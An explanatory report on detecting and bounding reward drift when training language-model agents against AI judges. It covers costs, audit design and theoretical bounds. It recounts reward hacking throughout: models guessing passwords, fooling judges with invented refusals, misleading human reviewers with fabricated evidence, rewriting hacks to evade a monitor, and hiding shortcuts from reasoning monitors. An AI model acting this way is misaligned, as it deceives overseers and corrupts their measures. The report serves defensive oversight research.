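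An alert triggers retuning of the judge's rubric on the enlarged set of labels. The new rubric must pass a manual review before use, and the old one stays available for rollback. No alert occurred during a five-week test on tens of millions of members, so Netflix has tested the retuning only offline.

The reviews were useful even without an alert, because raters found explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. These problems may not lower the judge's agreement with people, since both apply the same guidelines. When such a pattern recurred, staff rewrote the guidelines and then retuned the judges to match.

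### What AI laboratories report about training runs

Anthropic tested a main component of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The component detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to classify them as severe. It did not reliably detect a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it, or some models that completed only the graded part of a task. Confident wrong answers are how an agent exploits a judge, so the 90% figure may overstate how well the monitor would detect reward drift.

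The company also had a model rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below it. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

Human review can find problems that automatic monitoring overlooks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. Fairly early in the run, people reading the transcripts noticed that training was rewarding the model for guessing common passwords. Anthropic removed these tasks from later runs. In tests on tasks without the flaw, Mythos 5.1 and all the other models tested tried to guess passwords every time.

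Confirmed hacks can be very rare. An audit of 4,352 trajectories in *Occamy-1.0* (2026) found four, all from repeated attempts at the same task. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would have a 9% chance of including any. Removing or repairing that task would be more precise than changing the whole reward.

### What the judge calls cost

Li's main monitoring set-up costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge, which scores every output, contributes 0.125 to that figure, the strong judge's 30% sample contributes 0.30, and the anchor scores contribute 0.20. This set-up detected a fall in quality in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. A cheaper version cost 0.21 on the same scale but missed most of these falls.

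At Li's prices, having the strong judge score all 1,200 outputs costs $1.87, so with these fractions the two versions cost about $1.20 and $0.39. The 81-cent difference would rarely pay for even one human review. Neither figure includes the cost of labeling the 200 anchors.

A panel of three judges costs more than a single judge because all three must give a verdict on every criterion. With ten criteria and one call per criterion, that takes 30 calls per output. Mahmoud and colleagues found that grading medical criteria separately rather than together changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points, so three calls that each cover the whole rubric may be enough.

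### A budget for 20 checkpoints

Suppose the agent that summarises scientific papers has a run of 1,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 0. Suppose also that a human review takes 10 minutes at $60 an hour, or $10, and that a call to the training judge costs 1 cent. Each panel call reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, which costs 10 cents at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. We assume that calls to the other two panel members cost the same.

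| Item | Quantity | Cost | What one checkpoint can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | 200 labels once, 200 judge scores per checkpoint | $2,040 | Judge change of 0.05 |
| Panel of three | 300 outputs per checkpoint | $1,800 | Widening of 0.06 between panel and training judge |
| Checkable tasks | 300 tasks at $1, 50 human checks, 300 judge scores per checkpoint | $860 | Widening of 0.10 on these tasks |
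| Random human audit | 100 outputs per checkpoint | $20,000 | Widening of 0.10, even if every judge shares the flaw |
| Suspicious outputs | 30 reviews per checkpoint | $6,000 | An exploit in a tenth of them, with 96% probability |
| Confirming alarms | 100 reviews for each of two alarms | $2,000 | Whether the alarm was real |

Human work accounts for 93% of the $32,700 total. If a review took only two minutes, the total would be $8,300, and human work would still account for 73% of it. The detectable shifts assume one comparison with the starting checkpoint, an 80% chance of detection, and a standard deviation of 0.25 for the anchor score changes, the human gaps, and the panel gaps. A CUSUM could detect smaller shifts by combining results from several checkpoints.

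The anchor set is the best value for detecting judge change. For exploitation, the panel provides the most detection per dollar. It costs $90 per checkpoint, compared with $1,000 for the random human audit, and can detect a smaller shift. At the slower rate of exploitation above, the shift would become large enough for the panel to detect after about 150 steps and for the human audit to detect after 250. The panel loses this advantage if it shares the training judge's flaw.

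The team can also save money by combining human reviews with the panel's scores, as described earlier. If the differences between the two have a standard deviation of 0.15, then 50 reviews combined with the panel's 300 scores measure the gap about as precisely as 100 reviews alone. Halving the random audit would save $10,000, but only works while the panel stays that reliable.

Auditing 100 outputs only at every fourth checkpoint would save $15,000. But an exploit that fooled the panel could then continue for 200 steps before the next random audit, and at the faster rate the gap would widen by 0.40 instead of 0.10.

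## Drift that frozen judges and human audits miss

A team could pay for every item in that budget and still miss some drift, because each measurement relies on an assumption that training can undermine. A panel of judges doesn't help if the agent has found a way to fool them all, and human audits miss bad work that reviewers can't recognise.

| Cause of the blind spot | Why the usual measurements miss it | What can reveal it |
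|---|---|---|
| Outputs unlike the anchors | No stored item resembles them, and other judges may accept them too | People reading a few current outputs |
| An incomplete rubric | Every judge applies the same rubric | Comparisons made without the rubric |
| An edited rubric | Agreement on the benchmark stays the same | Human labels where the old and new versions disagree on the agent's own outputs |
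| Persuasive mistakes | Reviewers accept them | Exact checks, including checks of the reviewers |
| Changed human standards | New labels mean something different from old ones | New ratings of old outputs |
| Rare or delayed failures | The sample is too small or too early | Targeted searches and later follow-up |
| A measurement used in training | The agent learns to satisfy it | A separate measurement of what the agent did |

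### Outputs unlike anything in the anchor set

A judge can do well on stored items and still fail on outputs that only a trained agent would write. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 stored examples, with outputs from language models that had not trained against the judges. They measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect. Their agent later learned to fool the gold judge with invented refusals.

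| Training judge | Agreement on stored outputs | Did its agents' gold scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with those examples | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with those examples | 89.3 | Yes |

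The judge with the highest agreement on the stored outputs produced agents whose gold scores collapsed, while the judge with the lowest agreement produced agents whose gold scores rose throughout. Agreement on the stored outputs therefore did not predict this difference. The stored outputs also could not reveal that the rising gold scores might be false, because none of them used the trick that the agent later found.

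The trick also worked outside the experiment, on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, the agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second agent, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Agents built on two Qwen models did worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

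An outside benchmark with new prompts and a new judge would normally be good evidence of improvement. Here the judges were less independent than they appear, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge, and the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. A panel of judges from other companies might have caught the trick, although judges from different families also make many of the same errors.

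People could easily spot the strategy. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the agent's outputs and found the same strategy throughout, so a reviewer would probably have needed to read only one. The timing of the audit mattered more than its size. Gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster, so an audit at step 500 might have found nothing. A sudden acceleration in scores after hundreds of slow steps is a good reason for an extra audit, even when every judge's scores are improving.

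### An incomplete rubric

Accurate judges can also reward worse work if their rubric leaves out part of what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on 500 medical prompts, using the agent they had trained with their stronger judge. Their panel of three frontier models compared the agent's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't.

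The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. About 90% of their weight went to criteria for including content, such as stating a fact, listing symptoms or adding a disclaimer, and 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the agent met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations, since they did not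 train an agent on a more balanced rubric.

Training with the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it. Even in science, the trained agent won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

An independent benchmark can have the same weakness as the training rubric. The medical agent improved on HealthBench, but 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards inclusion.

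The comparison without a rubric isn't neutral either. Its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it may explain part of the preference for the original model. The judges were also language models, so physicians still need to confirm the result.

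A team can run the same comparison with people. At some checkpoints, reviewers see one answer from the starting agent and one from the current agent, in random order, and say which they would rather receive. They shouldn't see the rubric, because people who follow an incomplete rubric will miss what it leaves out. If they prefer the old answers but the new ones get higher rubric scores, the team should revise the rubric before replacing the judge.

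*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that edits to a rubric can preserve a judge's agreement with people on a benchmark while shifting its preferences on other tasks. The safeguards tested in the paper reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. When a rubric is revised, the judge should therefore score the agent's own recent outputs with both the old and new versions, and people should label some of the outputs whose scores differ.

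### Reviewers who are persuaded

Human labels on current outputs solve many of these problems, but only if people can tell good work from bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, can weaken that ability.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. For 250 questions per task,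 the researchers collected reviews of outputs from before and after training, without telling reviewers which model had produced each one.

| Task and source of reward | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
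| Programs; two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, reviewers did worse than random guessing after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

On the programming task, reviewers were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. On the reading task, the trained model's false arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence more convincing.

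The flawed reward seems to have made the models misleading. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The reading result may exaggerate the danger to a careful audit, because few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The programming reward also matched the reviewers' method unusually closely. A pilot study found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now long out of date. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of its likely size in a current model.

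A human audit can show progress that never happened if an agent's wrong outputs become more persuasive. Suppose an agent is right half the time throughout a run, but the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers accept rises from 30% to 48%. Measured quality rises by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, although true quality is unchanged. If the training judge's average score also rises by 0.09, the measured gap between score and quality stays constant while the true gap widens by 0.09.

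Reviewers need tools that supply evidence that doesn't depend on their own habits. The programming students could run the code, but some faulty programs still passed the tests they wrote. The dataset's own tests, which other people had written without a time limit and which averaged 34 per problem, exposed these programs. For a scientific summary, software could retrieve the sentence in the paper that supports each claim, including claims the reviewer wouldn't have thought to check. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had proposed many forms of AI assistance for reviewers, such as critiques and debate, but had seldom tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

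A team can also measure its reviewers' accuracy the way it measures its judge's, by including outputs from the current agent that it already knows to be right or wrong. The reviewers' false-positive rate at each checkpoint would show whether the agent's mistakes are becoming more persuasive. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48% with 80% probability takes about 110 wrong outputs at each checkpoint. That would double the cost of the audit in the previous section, so a team might do it only at the beginning, middle and end of a run.

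### Human standards that change

Reviewers' standards can also change. After reading hundreds of summaries, they may start to notice missing caveats they once overlooked, or get used to a style that once annoyed them. Ding and colleagues, citing earlier research, give this "criteria drift" as one reason evaluations can change even when the model's behaviour hasn't.

A change in reviewers' standards can look like exploitation. Suppose the judge gives the agent's summaries an average of 0.70 throughout, but reviewers who also used to give them 0.70 now give them 0.63. The gap on current outputs widens by 0.07, while the gap on the anchor set stays the same because its labels are old and the judge hasn't changed. Under the rule adapted from Li's monitor, this pattern points to exploitation, even though neither the agent nor the judge has changed. If reviewers become more lenient instead, the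 shift can hide exploitation of the same size.

The team can tell the difference by having people re-rate some outputs from step 0 without seeing the dates or original ratings, as it does when it replaces anchor items. If the change in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.25, the team needs about 100 old outputs to detect a shift of 0.07. It should run this check before acting on an exploitation alarm of about that size.

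If the new standard is better than the old one, the team should use it to relabel the anchor set and a sample of early outputs, then recalculate the gap at both points instead of simply subtracting the 0.07. The judge may have overrated the summaries from the start, which would be a reason to improve it but wouldn't be drift.

### Failures that are rare or delayed

Some failures will not appear in the audited sample, and others will appear there but be impossible for auditors to see. A random audit of 100 outputs would probably miss an exploit that appears in one output in 1,000, so finding it depends on the targeted searches described earlier.

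Delayed failures are harder to catch, because even a reviewer who reads the flawed output may find nothing wrong with it. A program can pass every test and then break when someone extends it six months later. A summary can omit a side effect that seems unimportant until a doctor relies on the summary. Training usually finishes long before such consequences appear. Liu and colleagues' 1,200-step runs, for example, took about five days each.

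Evidence that arrives after a run can still improve the next one. If the team keeps each output with its judge score, it can trace a complaint to the checkpoint that produced the output and search for similar cases. It can also test for some consequences early by asking a programmer to extend a sample of the agent's programs within a day or two, or by asking a reader to make a decision using only the agent's summary. These tests are too slow for every checkpoint but could be useful before a model's release. They also cover only the consequences the team has thought of.

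### Measurements that enter training

Like an exact check, a monitor can lose its value when the team trains on it. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal exploitation that isn't visible in the final output. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI reports that monitoring an agent's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could detect exploitation by o3-mini, a stronger model, on programming tasks. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward also produced more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as the optimisation was light.

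*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

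If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those left out rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have shown an improvement while the problem was getting worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

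The solutions still contained evidence of the unmentioned shortcuts. A team that monitors reasoning should therefore also inspect what the agent did, using a check that isn't part of the reward. If the two measurements begin to diverge, the reasoning may no longer be reliable. The team can also prevent accidents like Google's by removing the reasoning before an output reaches the training judge.

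Human audit labels can also become training data. Once a team has retrained its judge on the labels from a checkpoint, it needs new labels to measure that judge, ideally for outputs from the agent trained against the retrained judge.

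## From detecting drift to bounding it

After a checkpoint, a team might report that no alarm has sounded, that the judge–truth gap is at most x, or that the gap will stay below x until the next checkpoint. Each claim needs stronger support than the one before.

A test that raises no alarm is informative only if it would probably have caught the drift. In the 20-checkpoint budget described earlier, one random audit of 100 outputs would miss a 0.05 widening of the gap about 70% of the time. To claim that the gap is at most x, the team needs a random sample of the current agent's outputs, labels it can trust, and a margin for sampling error. To make a claim about the next 50 steps, it also needs a limit on how much the agent and the judge can change during those steps. The team has to impose that limit, because no measurement at the checkpoint can supply it.

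### A limit at one checkpoint

If a judge passes or fails each output and wrongly accepts a share e of all outputs, the gap identity given earlier implies that the judge–truth gap is at most e. This limit is usually tighter than the ceiling of 1 − accuracy.

Suppose people review a random 400 outputs and find that the judge wrongly accepted 20 of them, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit:

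e ≤ observed rate + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

Here n is the number of reviews and δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. With 400 reviews and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.061, so e is at most 0.111. If the limits at 20 checkpoints must all hold at once, each gets a δ of 0.0025, which raises the margin to 0.087 and the limit to 0.137.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. An exact binomial calculation uses the low observed rate instead, which lowers the limits to about 0.07 for one checkpoint and 0.09 for 20. Neither calculation accounts for reviewer mistakes. If reviewers miss half of the wrongly accepted outputs, the true limit is twice as high.

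### From one checkpoint to the next

While the judge stays frozen, the outputs that it wrongly accepts form a fixed set, and training changes only how often the agent produces them. The total-variation distance (TV) is the largest possible change in the probability of any set of outputs:

TV = ½ Σ |p_new(y) − p_old(y)|, summed over all possible outputs

It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no outputs in common. Pinsker's inequality states that it is at most √(KL/2), so:

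e(next) ≤ e(now) + √(KL/2)

| KL divergence since the last audit, in nats | Amount added to the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

A KL divergence of 0.02 nats raises the limit in the example from 0.137 to 0.237. At 2 nats, the bound no longer rules out the judge being wrong about every output. These figures are for whole outputs, but training software often reports KL divergence per token, and 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens.

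A better inequality would not make the bound useful at large distances. An agent that moves 2 nats can go from using a trick in 2% of its outputs to 67%, so any bound based only on KL divergence must allow for that.

Training usually goes much further than this. Wolf and colleagues' agents moved 50–200 nats from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of many outputs. Neighbouring checkpoints are closer together. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in Gao's runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a run reaches 100 nats after 1,000 steps by moving steadily in one direction, the agent moves about 0.25 nats in 50 steps, which adds 0.35 to the limit. Staying within 0.02 nats between audits would require an audit every 14 steps. At 400 reviews per audit and $10 per review, auditing the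 1,000-step run would cost about $280,000, compared with a total budget of $32,700 in the earlier example.

To bound future drift, the team must set a limit on the agent's distance in advance, measure that distance during training, and pause for an audit when the agent reaches the limit. A KL penalty can slow the agent's movement, but in Gao's experiments it acted like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

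The team can also measure total variation directly, since it equals an average over the new agent's outputs:

TV = average of max(0, 1 − p_old(y)/p_new(y))

Every term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. With 10,000 outputs the margin is 0.012, and the calculation needs no human labels. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are roughly normal, the distance is about 0.08 at 0.02 nats and 0.68 at 2 nats. Both are lower than Pinsker's limits, but the second is still too high to be useful.

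### When the judge changes too

A new judge may wrongly accept outputs that the old one rejected. Let c be the share of the new agent's outputs that the new judge accepts and the old judge rejects. Then:

e(next) ≤ e(now) + TV + c

The team can measure c by running both judges on the same current outputs. If c is 0.03, the limit in the example rises from 0.237 to 0.267. The new limit counts every newly accepted output as bad, so it is higher than necessary when the new judge is better than the old one.

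If another company hosts the judge and can replace it without notice, c could be anything up to 1, so the team can make claims about past checkpoints but not about the next one.

### Rewards that are safe to optimise without limit

A team would not need limits on movement if it could find a judge that was safe to optimise against indefinitely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

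That robot has only eight possible policies. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate all policies the same. Average reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so if the proxy's weights differ from the true reward's by more than a change of scale, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies with high proxy rewards doesn't avoid the problem.

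The result has an exception for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though a team's own judge may not be one. A team choosing which of 20 saved versions of an agent to release is working with such a set, so it can audit all 20 and compare the human ranking with the judge's. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be exploited. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, since training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

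### When to stop training

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, accept an imperfect proxy and calculate when to stop. They treat each reward function as a direction in the space of possible behaviour and assume that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Early in training, the proxy reward rises steeply for each unit of movement. Later the agent runs into limits, such as probabilities that can't fall below zero, and has to turn. The proxy reward then rises more slowly, and the true reward may fall. Their rule is to stop when:

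proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the slope falls below half of its maximum.

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but an average of 10–44% of the reward was lost, depending on the environment. If the team's value for θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

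Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle θ from expert judgments. This would be difficult when the agent is a language model, because θ gives equal weight to every possible output, and almost all possible strings of text are gibberish. An audit of the agent's own outputs measures agreement on a very different set of strings.

### Correlation and chi-squared divergence

An audit can estimate the main quantity in a bound by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. It is the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the starting agent's outputs. If r is positive:

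true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the starting agent, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward over the starting agent's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of p_new(y)/p_start(y) over the new agent's outputs, minus 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the judge's average score has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, true quality has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.375, so true quality may have fallen.

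Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL of 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With r at 0.8, the judge's average score would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. If the judge scores from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average can't rise by more than 10 standard deviations. Like the total-variation bound, this bound is useful only for small movements.

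With 400 labels, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.83. The chi-squared divergence is harder to estimate, because a few outputs with very large probability ratios can dominate the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a chi-squared penalty on a language model, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.94 with this penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 after training without a penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation between seeds under the KL penalty. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a team without access to that reward couldn't do. The experiment supports using a penalty but doesn't test the numerical bound.

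*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human feedback to correct a proxy reward. Under its assumptions, optimising the corrected reward can't leave the agent worse than the reference policy. That would rule out a collapse, but the agent could still lose improvements it had made since the start.

### Errors too extreme for a KL penalty

The total-variation bound works because a pass-or-fail error can't exceed 1. Some reward models produce unbounded scores, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence may then guarantee nothing. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and consider heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

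Suppose one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. An agent that learns to produce such outputs once in every 1,000 attempts raises its average score by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats from where it started. Larger and rarer errors can produce the same gain with even less divergence. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high, with a KL divergence near zero, while true quality is no better than at the start.

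If the errors have light tails, a small KL divergence limits how far the average error can move. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality indefinitely. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think its failure probably explains why Gao's gold scores eventually fell.

They looked for heavy tails in two reward models without training an agent. The larger model, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and an audit of 400 outputs has almost no chance of finding an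 error that occurs once in a billion outputs.

The simplest protection is to cap the score, if differences among very high scores don't reflect real differences in quality. GRPO already limits advantages in a similar way.

### Picking the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks the highest-scoring of N answers, is easier to analyse than training because the model doesn't change. The bounds concern *regret*, which is how much worse the selected answers are on average than those of some better policy. Regret depends on ε, the judge's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, and on the *coverage coefficient* C. C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the model, so it is large when the model rarely produces good answers.

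*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that worst-case regret can exceed 0.17 × ε × √N. If ε is 0.1, that is 0.07 for 16 answers and 0.27 for 256. More answers can make the result worse because the judge has more chances to pick one it overrates. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, cite another limit. For any method that samples and scores answers, there is a case in which the regret is at least ¼ × ε × √C.

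Jain and colleagues add random noise to each score before picking the highest. They did this to conceal whose preferences had trained the judge, but the noise also makes selection less sensitive to the judge's errors. If those errors are normally distributed with variance v and the noise has scale s, the selected answer's average error, or *hacking gap*, approaches v/s as the number of answers N grows. With an error standard deviation of 0.1 and a noise scale of 0.05, the gap approaches 0.20. Without noise, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good answers would be overrated by 0.32 on average, and this would keep rising with N.

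The noise scale that minimises regret in their analysis is ε/√C, but C is unknown in practice. An audit can estimate ε, though not very precisely. If 400 reviews give a mean squared error of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality allows a true value as high as 0.071, so ε could be as high as 0.27 instead of 0.1.

In tests with two language models and four reward models, ordinary best-of-N selection got worse beyond a certain N, while the noisy versions did not. This matches the theory's qualitative prediction, but the models stayed frozen, so the tests don't show whether the bounds would hold during training.

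A team can also use labels to set the strength of selection without relying on a theorem. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to choose the weights on the model's own probabilities and each judge's scores. A misleading judge can receive a negative weight. The method made selection more robust in tests on mathematics and questions about images, but it does not bound the gap.

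| Work | What a team must know | Can a random audit estimate it? | Test on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Whether the judge ever reverses the true ranking | It can find a reversal but not rule one out | None |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Angle between the rewards | Not from the agent's outputs alone | None |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Correlation and chi-squared divergence | Correlation only | The penalty, but not the bound |
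| Kwa and colleagues | Tail of the judge's errors | No | Reward-model scores, without training |
| Jain and colleagues | Judge's error and coverage | Error only | Selection from frozen models |

### Auditing the outputs that training reinforces

A random audit can understate the risk in the next update, because training favours the outputs that the judge scores highest. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in engineering design, where a predictive model screens candidates before expensive tests. If the model badly overrates a share p of the candidates, the chance that its top pick out of N is an overrated one can be as high as about N × p. In a GRPO group of eight, finding 1% of outputs badly overrated in a random audit could therefore mean up to about 8% among the top-scoring outputs.

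The remedy is to audit the winners, meaning the top-scoring output in each group. To be 95% confident that the judge badly overrates fewer than 5% of winners from groups of eight, a team would need about 480 reviews of random outputs without a failure, but only 59 if it reviewed just the winners. On three design tasks with complete ground truth, Ma and Zhao's audit results had rank correlations of 0.89–0.99 with search performance, compared with as low as 0.33 for R², an ordinary measure of predictive accuracy.

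Ma and Zhao also prove that a search can freely use a model's predictions to decide what to try next, but that a search that treats them as measurements can certify the wrong choice without any true test. For a training team, this means the judge's own scores can't justify renewed trust in the judge, although they can still make human audits more precise, as described earlier.

This kind of guarantee no longer holds once the predictive model or the mix of candidates changes. In reinforcement learning the agent changes at every step, so the team must again add a term for movement. That term is larger for the winners of groups of eight, because the KL divergence between two groups of eight independent outputs is eight times the divergence for a single output. If the agent moves by 0.02 nats per output, the term adds 0.28 to the limit instead of 0.10.

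*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adjusts the training updates instead. For each output, it calculates how much the reward model can be perturbed before the advantage changes sign, and it reweights training accordingly. This can keep the agent from learning from the least reliable signals, but it only certifies the direction of an update and doesn't limit how far the judge's scores can be from the truth.

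### Joining continuous audits to training

Recent audit methods let a team inspect the results after every label and stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges' scores with human labels and adapts its audits as results arrive. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) compares several systems, keeping one running interval for each system's average judge score and another for the average human correction. Both methods, like the e-process of Ameur and colleagues, estimate averages that stay fixed while the labels come in, so none of their guarantees carries over from one training step to the next.

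A team can bound reward drift by freezing the agent at each audit and treating that version as a separate target. With 20 audits, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and reviewers continue until the upper limit on the rate of wrongly accepted outputs is low enough. Training then resumes until the agent has moved as far as the remaining margin allows. If the team will tolerate a rate of 0.15 and the audit gives a limit of 0.09, the agent may move by a total-variation distance of 0.06. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of up to 0.007 nats keeps the agent within that distance. This allows about eight steps in the run that reaches 100 nats after 1,000 steps.
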